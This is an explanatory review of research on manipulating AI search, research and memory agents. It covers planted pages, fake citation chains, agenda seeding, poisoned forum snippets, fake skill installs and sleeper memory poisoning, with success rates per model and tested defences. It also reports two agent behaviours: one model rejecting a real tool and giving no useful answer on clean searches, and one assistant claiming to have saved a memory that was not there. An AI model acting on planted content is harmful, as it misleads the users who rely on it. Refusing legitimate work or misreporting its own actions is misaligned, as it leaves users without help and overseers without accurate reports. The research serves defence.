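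Asking several agents for a second opinion may not help if they all read the same pages. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared one feed of evidence. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when they decided by majority vote or when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

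### Answers that move without an endorsement

An agent can avoid recommending the product and still give a worse answer. Chen and colleagues had the judge score each answer from 0 (it matches the reference answer) to 1 (the attacker's claim has replaced the reference answer). An answer that presents the product as one hedged option among others scores 0.5. If an answer didn't endorse the product but scored at least 0.3 higher than the same model's clean answer, they called it a silent shift.

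After failed citation chains, 15.0% of answers had shifted this far, compared with 9.6% for forged authority and 8.8% for false agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no endorsements but still had eight silent shifts in its 264 attack cases.

Some of these silent shifts are probably noise. Hidden instructions almost never work, yet 2.5% of the answers after they failed also count as silent shifts. Some answers judged not to endorse the product moved by more than 0.9, which is close to a complete takeover. The judgments may have been inconsistent, or the answers may have differed from the reference for other reasons. In 38 of the 572 clean runs, the answer scored at least 0.5 with no planted page. The higher rates for citation chains still suggest a real effect, but 15.0% likely overestimates it.

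The researchers also asked for credibility ratings from a judge that saw only the question and the answer. They then gave the same instructions to the model that had written the answer. For the consumer technology questions, the results were:

| Outcome of the attack | Answers | Outside rating | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 669 | 0.747 | 0.796 |
| Succeeded | 189 | 0.297 | 0.609 |

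GPT-5.4-mini, again the outside judge, gave low marks to answers that endorsed the fake product, even though it wasn't told about the attack. The models that wrote those answers rated them about twice as high.

Part of the gap could come from which models are in each row. The answers in the second row come mostly from the models that were easiest to mislead, and those models may rate everything highly. Still, an agent's check of its own recommendation is an unreliable safeguard. A different model might do better, and it wouldn't need to see the web pages, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether such ratings could identify individual corrupted answers.

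### What a warning can do

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to be careful. Chen and colleagues wrote a warning based on OWASP's advice for language model applications and tested it on three models. They told the agent to rank sources by reliability, treat web content as potentially hostile, and require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim.

With the warning, the overall success rate of the attacks fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. On Gemini, hidden facts no longer worked at all, but citation chains still worked in 68.2% of cases, slightly more than without the warning. This isn't very surprising, since an attacker's three fake pages can appear to satisfy a rule that asks for two or three independent sources.

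The software around the model also affects the results. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, comes with its own instructions and tools. Running the models inside it lowered the overall rate for DeepSeek and MiniMax. For Gemini, it raised the success rate of forged authority from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers don't know which part of OpenClaw caused this.

Luo and Chen found that a prompt urging scepticism raised the rate of fake recommendations among the commercial models in FORGE by 24 percentage points on average, and by 44 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in two smaller models had a similar effect. The models tended to reason their way to recommending the fake, and misled answers often cited popularity or community discussion that appeared nowhere in the altered pages.

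Defences did somewhat better in *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used 600 recommendation cases. Rewritten seller pages raised the rate at which agents recommended flawed products by up to 83.2 percentage points. Simple defences lowered the rate by up to 39.2 points, but none returned it to its level before the attack.

### Fake skills and refused real ones

A recommendation can also lead straight to an action. Agents such as OpenClaw can install skills, packages that add abilities such as booking flights or running a payroll. If an attacker gets an agent to recommend a fake skill, its answer may include the command that installs it.

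Chen and colleagues wrote ten OpenClaw scenarios of this sort and gave them to the two models that had done best in the main test. When three planted pages promoted an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it and supplied the install command in all ten scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused each time.

The outcome reversed when the search results were clean. GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, and in eight of the ten cases it rejected OpenClaw or the idea of using one of its skills, although OpenClaw is real. When the researchers changed four of the scenarios so that the agent would only read information, such as flight prices, and not act on it, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three of the four.

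GPT-5.4-mini also failed outside OpenClaw. Across 18 scenarios in three skill systems, it accepted 17 fake skills, although it had endorsed almost nothing in the main test. The larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini may have relied on prior knowledge of antivirus software and index funds, and it would have had much less prior knowledge of skills for a new program. The numbers are small, and the researchers chose the scenarios to expose the mechanism, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens to users.

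The refusals also affect how to interpret the 0.0% in the main table, because SearchGEO's success rate only records whether the agent endorsed the invented product. An agent that never recommended anything would get a perfect 0.0% without helping the hiker find insurance.

FORGE measures this drawback for two filters that use consensus to decide which products to allow. The filters reduced fake recommendations but also suppressed 52–79% of legitimate ones. Such a filter could easily exclude a small, honest insurer with excellent mountain rescue cover.

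### Rewriting one page until it works

SearchGEO gives the attacker one attempt with a fixed text, but a real company can change its website, ask an assistant the same question again and see whether the answer has improved. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) automated that process in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*.

The researchers asked two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels or wildlife tours in real cities. They saved the pages the models found and chose a real business that was missing from the list or at the bottom of it. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the attacker and edited one page that mentioned the business. After each edit, the target model answered again from the same pages in the same order, and the attacker saw the result. The attacker had up to 20 attempts with each technique.

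The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials and in none of the 160 control runs with the original pages. When the researchers replayed each winning edit ten times in new sessions, the business came first 80.5% of the time overall, 93.6% on Haiku and 58.3% on Sonnet. The 50% success rate may not hold for other questions, because the 124 trials cover only eight combinations of question and model, and a quarter of the trials used only techniques that had already done well.

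As in SearchGEO, claims worked better than instructions. Pages with made-up rankings and similar claims in their visible text reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for instructions. In one run, a tour operator's page at first used general praise, and the model gave the operator only an honourable mention. The attacker then switched to specific, invented figures in the style of the reviews the model had cited for competitors, and the operator rose to second place. The model still attributed the figures to the operator's marketing, but two attempts later it put the operator first and stated them as fact.

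Persistence had its clearest effect in the trials that used all 23 techniques. On the first attempt, the attacker reached first place in 13.0% of trials on Haiku and none on Sonnet 5. After up to 20 attempts, those rates were 60.9% and 26.1%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with SearchGEO's, because SIREN promotes a real business that may well deserve a mention. Even so, a model that scores zero against a fixed set of texts, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, might not resist an attacker who keeps trying. Caville and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of having more attempts.

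### Getting a page into the results

Two years earlier, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) had shown in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that this kind of manipulation worked on public search assistants. They put up pages for fictional cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between them and real ones. Copilot recommended the fictional camera 34.0% of the time, and 59.4% of the time when the page contained a hidden instruction, compared with 57.9% for cameras from established brands such as Nikon.

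Hidden instructions were the most effective way to manipulate search assistants in those tests, but they had almost no effect in SearchGEO. Nestaas and colleagues also found that sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller gained by planting instructions whatever the others did, but when all of them did it, the assistants recommended every product less often.

Their pages didn't rank well in ordinary searches, so they told the assistant to look on their own website. SearchGEO, FORGE and SIREN also assume that the attacker has already got a page into the results. This is the biggest difference between these experiments and what would happen to the hiker. If Corvane's three pages all appeared in one search out of ten, and her agent endorsed Corvane in 77% of those, it would endorse Corvane in about 8% of searches overall.

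Many systems also reorder search results with a second program, called a reranker, and pass only the top few to the model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for leaving this step out. Caville and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that an attack can work when its text is given directly to a model but still fail to get through a full search system.

An attacker doesn't always need a successful website of its own. Luo and Chen checked who could publish on the pages that their 225 product searches returned. In 52.4% of the searches, the first result was a forum, blog platform or similar site where anyone with an account can write. Corvane could post its recommendation there and benefit from the site's existing rank. The makers of the televised Apollo-9 hoax showed that this is possible for an invented product.

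SearchGEO also does not test a personal agent's memory. Every question starts in a fresh session, which the researchers had to arrange specially for OpenClaw because it would otherwise have carried earlier questions and answers into later ones. The hiker's agent has no such reset, so it may save its recommendation of Corvane and find it again the next time she plans a trip.

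## Whether agents that search more are harder to mislead

In SearchGEO, up to three of the ten results in the agent's first search were planted pages. An agent that ran a dozen more searches would read many other pages and could check the planted claim against them. Research agents such as OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research work this way, and may visit hundreds of pages for one report. If the extra searches reduce the influence of planted pages, the hiker could protect herself from Corvane by choosing one of these slower agents.

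### How a research agent works

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies and divides the agent's work into retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report writing. The agent breaks the hiker's question into smaller ones, such as what a mountain rescue costs in Norway and which insurers pay for it. It writes search queries for each, opens some of the results and takes notes. The notes raise new questions, so it searches again. After several rounds, the agent merges its notes, tries to settle contradictions and writes a report with citations.

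An agent can retrieve planted content from Corvane's own pages or from a comment on someone else's page. A website can also show agents different text from what it shows people, so a reader who follows the citation finds nothing wrong.

Planning gives the attacker a second way to mislead the agent, because what the agent has read determines what it looks for next. A page that Corvane plants can match any query the agent writes along the way, even if it doesn't match the hiker's question. *FORGE* (2026), which is unrelated to Luo and Chen's test of the same name, describes how one early document can steer the research plan so that later rounds retrieve more planted pages.

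When the agent merges its notes, planted pages that agree with each other can look like independent confirmation. Most systems let the model judge which sources are credible. In the finished report, a false claim may appear among dozens of correct citations, and few readers will check it. The agent may also save the claim to memory.

Only nine of the 34 studies deal with planning, the step that most distinguishes a research agent from one that searches once.

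### One bad page among good ones

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding one unreliable page to real search results. It used 300 test cases, 60 in each of five categories: advertising, biased content, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation. For each case, a model wrote the unreliable page, and the software added it to the end of the list of results.

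The researchers tested 17 models in three kinds of agent. The simplest, a search workflow, sends the user's question to the search engine word for word and gives the model the results. The tool-calling agent decides when to search and can do so up to three times. The research agent splits the question into several queries and can run up to three rounds of searches, reviewing its findings after each round.

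The attacks succeeded most often against GPT-4.1-mini in the search workflow, at a rate of 90.5%. With the same model, the rate fell to 77.8% in the tool-calling agent and 57.4% in the research agent. The choice of model mattered even more, since the rate was only 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling. Misinformation worked best overall, while prompt injection never worked on GPT-5 with tool calling.

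These rates are higher than a random set of bad pages would produce, because Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if its page had misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a trial run. They say the figures measure how susceptible the agents are rather than how often deployed agents fail.

To find out why the research agent did better, they varied the number of searches. In the "free" rows below, GPT-4.1-mini could stop before reaching the limit. In the "forced" rows, it had to use every search. The figures are success rates in percent.

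| Agent | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, free | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Tool calling, forced | 49.9 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Research agent, free | 63.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Research agent, forced | 59.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

Raising the limit did not help the free tool-calling agent, which often stopped after too few searches. When it was required to keep searching, it did better than the research agent. So the research agent's original advantage came largely from searching more, not from weighing evidence better.

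This is the best evidence that more searching helps, but the test's design favoured that result. The attacker's page appeared only in the first search, so each later search added only real results. Real results can also be a problem. In a separate sample, Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked results came from content farms and similar sites. At that rate, an agent that reads 45 results would see about two from such sites.

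### Planted content in every round

In their review, Luo and colleagues describe Breadcrumbing, a 2026 attack by Li and colleagues that adds one planted entry to the results of every query. Agents that follow up and cross-check often dilute the effect of a single planted page. In Breadcrumbing, however, the attacker writes the entries to support each other, so each further search brings in more false support and the success rate rises significantly. Luo and colleagues conclude that the number of entries an attacker can add per round matters more than the total.

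An attacker would need unusual access to do this, such as an advertising slot in the results, a compromised search service or a malicious search tool. A company like Corvane has an easier option, because a research agent's many searches often lead back to the same few pages.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) is the Cornell Tech research that Search Engine Journal cited. It tested three open research systems that used GPT-4o-mini (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) on 176 questions across 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs they retrieved were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. In at least ten of the 11 topics, each system retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 product-comparison questions.

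The WARP attack adds a short text to a page that already comes up often in searches, so the attacker doesn't have to build a website or guess the agent's queries. To avoid tampering with real forums, the researchers intercepted the search results and edited those instead. For each topic, they added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to one page's snippet.

Co-STORM received the altered snippet in 60.6% of runs. It cited the page every time and named the invented product in about half of those runs, or 30.7% of all runs. Across the three systems, reports named the product in 38–51% of the runs where the snippet came back. (The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but that doesn't fit Co-STORM's results.)

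The system that searched more was more likely to find the altered page. STORM retrieved an average of 28.4 different pages per question and received the altered snippet in 76.2% of runs, while OmniThink retrieved 5.9 pages and received it in 57.4%. The systems also differ in other ways, which may explain part of this gap. No report named the product unless the system had retrieved the altered page.

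The search engine chooses the snippet text, so a real comment might not appear in it. The researchers therefore also added their text to the end of full Reddit threads, where it made up at most 4% of the words. Reports still named the product in 30–53% of the runs that retrieved the thread. The simulation doesn't account for moderators deleting such comments.

The topic made a large difference. When the search returned the altered snippet, reports named an invented roadside assistance service in 66.7–100% of runs, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. Travel insurance is probably closer to roadside assistance than to cryptocurrency. Questions about weight-loss supplements almost never led to the altered page, because few user-written pages appeared repeatedly in the results.

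It isn't clear how well WARP would work on commercial products, because the researchers couldn't intercept those products' searches and refused to plant text on the live web. They found that 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations pointed to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) of OpenAI Deep Research's. After early publicity about the research, a subreddit on medical supplements recognised that it was already a target of text planted to mislead agents and changed its moderation.

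Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that ignores user-written pages altogether is safe from the attack but writes worse reports.

### Searching without checking

An agent can search many times without checking the claim that matters. Bi and colleagues tested ten agents on 120 shopping questions and recorded each step. They kept the fake brand and its false claim the same but varied the presentation across three levels. At the first level, a page simply asserts the claim. At the second, the claim is part of a natural-looking guide or review. At the third, the pages add ratings, certificates and test reports that seem to confirm it.

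For two of the models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers compared repeated searching with a version that searched once, received the full pages and had to answer. Both models endorsed the fake brand less often when they searched repeatedly, even on questions where both versions had seen it, so the agents weren't just missing the planted pages. But they became little or no better at recognising what was wrong with the evidence.

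Part of the reason may be that agents rarely look into a brand they have come across. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent information on the fake brand and then opened a new page that the attacker hadn't planted. Agents averaged between 5 and 12 tool calls per question, but made such a check in only about 2% of the runs where they had seen the brand. The number of calls is a poor guide to an agent's resistance. Claude Opus 4.8 made 6 calls per question and GPT-5.6-sol made nearly 12, yet they endorsed the fake brand in 40% and 43% of the runs where they had seen it, averaged over the three levels.

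A warning about poisoned pages raised the rate of checking to about 17% at all three levels. Endorsement still rose as the evidence looked better, from 28.6% at the first level to 38.6% at the third, and checks changed the outcome less often.

Few runs show what happens when an agent accepts the brand and then checks it. With the warning, there were 23 such runs across all ten agents, and the agent dropped the brand in 17 of them. This suggests that checking works fairly well, though the sample is small and may favour agents that were already doubtful.

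### When the attacker chooses what to search for

More searching can also help the attacker. In their review, Luo and colleagues test an attack they call agenda seeding, which changes the standard the agent uses to compare products.

The experiment used five invented products in each of 20 categories, such as portable power stations, and ordinary reviews written for them. In each category, one product was clearly the best, and the attacker promoted the third-best. The attacker's first page was a buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but introduced a made-up measure of quality, described as important and often overlooked. The guide never mentioned the attacker's product. Two more pages reported that this product scored far above the rest on the new measure.

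The researchers compared this with three pages that simply called the product the best, and with the same three pages plus an instruction to AI assistants. The agent searched in three rounds and ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent ranked the attacker's product first, with 100 runs per cell.

| Planted pages | Many honest pages | Few honest pages |
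|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Praise for the product | 0 | 6 |
| Praise and an instruction | 5 | 1 |
| New measure of quality | 16 | 28 |

Repeated searching protected the agent against plain praise, or at least didn't undo the effect of the honest reviews, but it didn't protect against the made-up measure. The agent searched for that measure by name in 72% of runs with many honest pages and 88% of runs with few.

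When the agent could search for only one round instead of three, the attack's success rate on Qwen and DeepSeek fell from 12.5% to 6.2%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is in the opposite direction from SafeSearch's result. The agent had more chances to follow the attacker's lead in three rounds than in one.

The models also used the measure differently. DeepSeek included it in every report but rarely let it decide the ranking, and chose the attacker's product in 2.5% of runs with many honest pages, compared with 30% for Kimi-K3. The experiment used a collection of 360 ordinary pages and a simple search engine, so these percentages are weak evidence of how commercial agents would behave.

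Corvane could do the same by publishing a guide that invents a "claims response index" for travel insurers. The agent might then look up the index, find Corvane at the top and never look into mountain rescue.

The defences had mixed results. A filter for planted instructions found nothing, because the attack didn't use any. Discarding follow-up queries that strayed too far from the original question didn't lower the success rate either, because the made-up measure was close enough to the topic. The same method had worked better in *FORGE*, where, by the review's account, it cut the rate at which planted content spread from 38.5% to 18.3%, though on just ten questions. A warning to cross-check sources lowered agenda seeding's success rate from 20.0% to 8.8% on Qwen and DeepSeek. But with the warning and no attack, the agent picked the best product in only 86.2% of runs instead of 100%, mostly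 because it declined to pick one.

### True pages that answer a different question

The attacks described so far depend on something false. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) misled agents with true pages. In one example, an agent is asked which film officially won Best Picture. It finds an accurate page about the film the presenters first announced by mistake, and gives that film as its answer.

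Researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks for search agents and, for each one, wrote a closely related question with a different answer. They then supplemented the agent's search results with pages that correctly answered the related question. Three models, Tongyi Deep Research, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered each original question three times with these pages and three times without.

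Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Tongyi had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0% on XBench, where it gave the related question's answer in 27.0% of runs. GPT-5 mini fell from 65.0% to 52.7% on the same benchmark. The pages sometimes helped. Gemini's accuracy on another benchmark rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, partly because it could use the related answer as a clue.

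Gemini 3 Flash read less than Tongyi on XBench and was harder to mislead. It lost only 3.3 points, although it had done worst of the 13 models in SearchGEO. In a sample of 100 runs per model, the added pages came up in every run, but Gemini opened one in only 2 runs, compared with 74 for Tongyi.

Reading honest pages earlier in a long search did not appear to protect Tongyi. It gave the wrong answer for 15 of 100 questions when the true but misleading page appeared late, compared with 9 when it appeared early. The six-question difference is only weak evidence that misleading pages do more harm when they appear late.

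Fact-checking fails here because it tests a statement against the world and not against the user's question. Suppose Corvane publishes a page showing that it sells the cheapest two-week policy for Norway, and this is true. The agent recommends Corvane, and a fact-checker confirms the price. A filter for unreliable sources has no reason to remove the page either. The mistake is that the hiker needs mountain rescue, which the cheapest policy excludes. (The benchmark questions weren't requests for advice, and the researchers wrote each page to fit a question they already knew. A seller would have to guess, though "cheapest travel insurance for Norway" isn't hard to guess.)

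When GPT-5 mini was told to keep the question's requirements fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported, it gave the related answer 14.3% of the time, down from 20.7%.

### What a list of citations leaves out

If the agent's evidence trail contains only citations, the hiker can open Corvane's price page and confirm that it matches the report. Luo and colleagues note that, in general, checking citations can confirm that a report matches its sources, but not that the sources are true. When the page is true, even checking its accuracy isn't enough. The trail would also have to record which question the agent used the page to answer and what the user had asked for.

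A citation to a forum thread points to the whole thread, but the recommendation may come from one comment that somebody posted recently and has since deleted. To find that comment, an investigator would need a copy of the text as the agent read it.

Agenda seeding is even harder to trace, because the page that misled the agent may look harmless. The agent's report would cite the test results for the made-up measure. It might also cite the buying guide, but a list of citations doesn't show that the guide caused the agent to search for those results.

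Luo and colleagues tried recording that link. If a follow-up query used a term that only one website had mentioned, they labelled the pages found by that query as depending on a single source and instructed the agent not to let those pages decide the outcome. This lowered agenda seeding's success rate from 20.0% to 15.0%, and the agent still picked the best product every time when there was no attack. But when the attacker mentioned the measure on two websites, the label made almost no difference (18.8% without it and 17.5% with it). Recording how the agent reached a page was useful, but counting websites was a poor test of whether they were independent.

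### When more searching helps

SafeSearch and the agenda-seeding experiment reach different conclusions about whether extra searches help, probably because their searches could find different things. Extra searches help when the attacker has only one page and the rest of the web is reliable. They help much less, or do harm, when the attacker's pages also appear in later results, as in Breadcrumbing, or when the searches keep leading back to one page that anyone can edit.

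It also matters whether honest pages cover the product. Three pages of praise almost never worked in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where honest reviews had already placed the product third and the agent could find evidence against the praise. Three agreeing pages worked far more often in SearchGEO, whose products were invented, so honest pages were unlikely to mention them. Corvane may have few independent reviews, but its policy document excludes mountain rescue. Searching for that document would help the hiker more than ten more searches for the best travel insurance.

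The studies also disagree about whether step-by-step reasoning helps. Turning it on lowered endorsement by 9 to 20 percentage points in two models in Bi and colleagues' test, but raised it in two smaller models in Luo and Chen's test. Bi and colleagues' agents could search for new evidence when they had doubts, while Luo and Chen's models could only produce more arguments from the same altered pages. That could explain the difference, but the two tests also used different models and different fakes, and neither compared reasoning with and without the ability to search.

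## False memories planted through a document

Unlike planted search results, the packing article is no longer in the agent's context when the hiker asks about insurance, but the false memory it created is. Pulipaka and colleagues call this sleeper memory poisoning. Their study, first published in May 2026, measures how often each step of the attack succeeds.

In their tests, the user hands the assistant a document and asks an ordinary question about it. (An agent that finds the hostile page by itself is a different case.) The attacker controls the document and nothing else. Because the assistant has to store the false memory, load it later and act on it, the success rate is a product of three rates:

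success rate = injection rate × retrieval rate × usage rate

The injection rate is the share of documents that lead to a stored memory with the attacker's meaning. The retrieval rate is the share of those memories that the system loads in a later session. The usage rate is the share of those sessions in which the false memory affects the answer or the agent's actions. The second and third rates include only cases that passed the previous step, so multiplying all three gives the success rate over all attempts.

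### The documents and the later sessions

The researchers made 700 pairs, each containing a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including court rulings, earnings calls, emails, tweets and web pages.

The study gives 500 pairs behaviour goals, where the false memory is a statement about the user meant to influence later answers. Of these, 211 are commercial, 196 are political, and 93 invent a personal detail such as a debt or an illness. The researchers used industries such as insurance and travel to generate the commercial ones, so the Corvane line would fit well among them. The other 200 pairs have action goals, where the false memory is meant to make an agent with tools do something harmful. One example is an invented preference for leaving a liability clause out of job offers.

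Another 400 tests cover the later sessions. Half are conversations with three to six user messages, and half are office tasks in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw. In each half, 100 tests are related to the false memory and 100 aren't. The related tests touch on the memory's subject but don't ask for what the attacker wants, much as the hiker asks about travel insurance without mentioning Corvane.

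The study tested six models, each with its own memory tool and then with a separate model managing memory under instructions adapted from Mem0. This manager receives the user's request and the assistant's answer but not the document, so a false claim from the document can reach it only if the assistant repeats the claim in its answer.

### How often assistants stored the false memory

For each kind of memory system, the researchers used one general-purpose attack text and changed only the false memory inside it. The text for models with their own tool asks the model to save the claim. The researchers refined this text by automated trial and error on other models. The text for the manager set-up only asks the assistant to acknowledge the claim, so that the claim appears in the answer, where the manager can pick it up. The table gives the injection rates in percent.

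| Model | Behaviour, own tool | Behaviour, manager | Action, own tool | Action, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never stored an action goal, but it stored nearly two thirds of the behaviour goals. A false preference for an insurer looks much more like something a user might say than an instruction to weaken a security setting does.

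An older attack, in which the planted text poses as a user's review, worked in only 4.2% of behaviour cases on GPT-5.5, compared with 99.8% for the refined text. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.5 only with the older attack would have thought its memory was fairly safe.

The rates are lower with a manager, probably because two models have to fail, although the different attack text may also contribute. The size of the reduction depends on the manager. When the researchers replayed the same exchanges to five small manager models, the average injection rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so a product with a stricter manager would probably have lower rates than those in the table.

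In a smaller test, the researchers varied the wording of the text for models with their own tool. Openly asking GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 to save something worked more than nine times out of ten, while mentioning the same thing in passing worked less than one time in ten. With search results, by contrast, false facts worked much better than instructions. An agent may believe a false review, but it has little reason to save a stray remark from a document to the user's profile. Because the attack relies mostly on an explicit request, it is a prompt injection, and a filter can look for that request.

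### The model and the software around it

Each company shows documents to its model in its own format and describes the memory tool in its own words. Pulipaka and colleagues swapped these set-ups among three models to separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up, running 100 documents through each combination. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory 97% of the time in the ChatGPT-style set-up, 3% in the Claude-style one and 1% in the Gemini-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it 36% of the time in its own set-up and 77% in the ChatGPT-style one.

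One likely reason is how each set-up presents the document. The ChatGPT-style set-up pastes it in as plain text, with nothing to separate it from the user's own words, while the other two put it in labelled fields. The researchers swapped whole set-ups, though, so they can't tell which part mattered most. Kimi and DeepSeek ran in a generic set-up derived from ChatGPT's, which may account for some of their high rates.

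Claude still partly resisted action goals after the swap. In the ChatGPT-style set-up, it stored 98% of behaviour goals but only 56% of action goals, while GPT-5.5 stored 94% of action goals. So training seems to protect Claude against the more obviously harmful memories, and its software provides much of the protection against the rest.

When Claude wrote no memory, it openly refused in 41.9% of the behaviour cases and 61.2% of the action cases, often telling the user that the document contained an embedded instruction. The other models mostly answered the question without mentioning the instruction. Both responses protect the user's memory equally well, but an open refusal is more useful because it can warn her that the document is hostile. Without that warning, she may pass it on to a colleague.

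### Retrieving the memory

In the main tests of later sessions, a small model read the user's request and picked the stored memories that seemed relevant. It picked the false memory in 90–98% of the related tests and 3–18% of the unrelated ones. The researchers had reworded the false memories to resemble likely questions, so a less careful attacker might succeed less often.

How often a false memory enters the context depends on how the system retrieves memories. Some systems, including ChatGPT according to the researchers, load every stored memory, so false ones are always included. The researchers also tested retrieval by embeddings, with a pool of 40 to 60 memories. When the software loaded the five closest matches, it included the false behaviour memories for 3–6% of unrelated questions. When it loaded fifteen, the rate rose to 34–44%.

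The software loaded false action memories in at least 98% of the unrelated tasks, even when it loaded only five memories. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that office requests and work instructions are close in meaning. The harmless memories in the pool may also have been mostly personal, in which case any note about work would have ranked near the top.

A planted memory can stay available for a long time. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes an instruction planted in an email during the first session that was still being added to the agent's context before session 20, because the memory software Letta always shows that part of memory to the model. In another example, a harmless fact matched the question, and the software followed a link from it to the poisoned record. A search for the closest notes alone would not have found that record.

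### Using the memory

The researchers didn't carry forward the memories that each model had stored. Claude would have had only about 15 action memories to test. They put the false memories into the store themselves, in the wording a model had used when asked directly to save them. (Claude refused to save 43.5% of the action goals even then, and the researchers borrowed another model's wording for those.)

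In related conversations, the false memory influenced the answer in 42% of cases on GPT-5.4, 54% on GPT-5.5, 69% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 78% on Kimi K2.6, 83% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two GPT models stored nearly everything, but their answers were influenced least often. In unrelated conversations, the rate was 0–6%.

"Influenced" is a weaker standard than endorsement. The judge, another language model, rated each conversation from 1 to 4, and a single mild hint in the attacker's direction was enough for a 2, which counts as use. Across all conversations, related or not, the memory clearly shaped the answer (a rating of 3 or 4) in 16.0% for GPT-5.4 and 38.0% for DeepSeek. The judge's ratings agreed fairly well with human annotators' ratings on a sample of 50.

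In the office tasks, agents acted on a related false memory in 60% of cases with Claude and 89% with Gemini; the other four models fell in between. These rates include attempts as well as completed actions. Pulipaka and colleagues presented the work at ICML, and the abstract on the conference site describes the study's headline range of 60–89% as a share of successful injections. In the results, though, the range is how often agents used a false memory once it was in context, and it covers only related tasks. Across related and unrelated tasks together, the rate was 33–53%.

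### Multiplying the three steps

On a related office task, the formula puts a hostile document's success rate at about 67% against DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.885 × 0.95 × 0.80) and about 4% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60). Nearly all of Claude's protection comes from the first step, because it rarely stores the false memory. Once the memory is stored, Claude retrieves it about as often as the other models do and acts on it 60% of the time.

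These products combine rates from separate experiments. The researchers also measured the effect directly by following the same cases from the document to the later task. The table shows percentages for action goals and related tasks.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Used | Product | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 | 79 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 69 | 65 |
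| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 | 57 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 | 63 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | 67 | – |

DeepSeek was not measured directly, so its 67% is unconfirmed. The product is close to the measured rate for four of the other five models. The exception is GPT-5.4, which stored 81% of the false memories in the direct test instead of 97%. That difference is too large to be chance, so the attack text or the set-up probably differed.

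Claude's 3% is three cases out of 100. In all three, the system retrieved the memory and the agent acted on it.

The results for behaviour goals are more relevant to the hiker, since the Corvane line is one of those goals. For these, the directly measured rates on related questions were 41% for GPT-5.4, 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58% for GPT-5.5, 69% for Kimi and 74% for Gemini. On unrelated questions, no model exceeded 1%. The action results alone would make Claude seem nearly immune.

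These success rates apply only when the user opens the hostile document and later asks about the right subject. If one in fifty readers of the packing article later asks about travel insurance, Corvane's chance of success with any given reader on GPT-5.5 drops from 58% to about 1%. But publishing the article costs almost nothing, and each person who has it summarised gives Corvane another chance.

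### Tests on public assistants

The set-ups in these experiments are reconstructions, based partly on leaked instructions. To check them, the researchers uploaded 25 documents to each of four assistants through their public websites. The false memory was saved 24 times each on ChatGPT and Claude, 22 times on Kimi and 16 times on Gemini. In some Gemini runs, the assistant said that it couldn't form memories although the feature was on, or said that it had saved one when none was visible.

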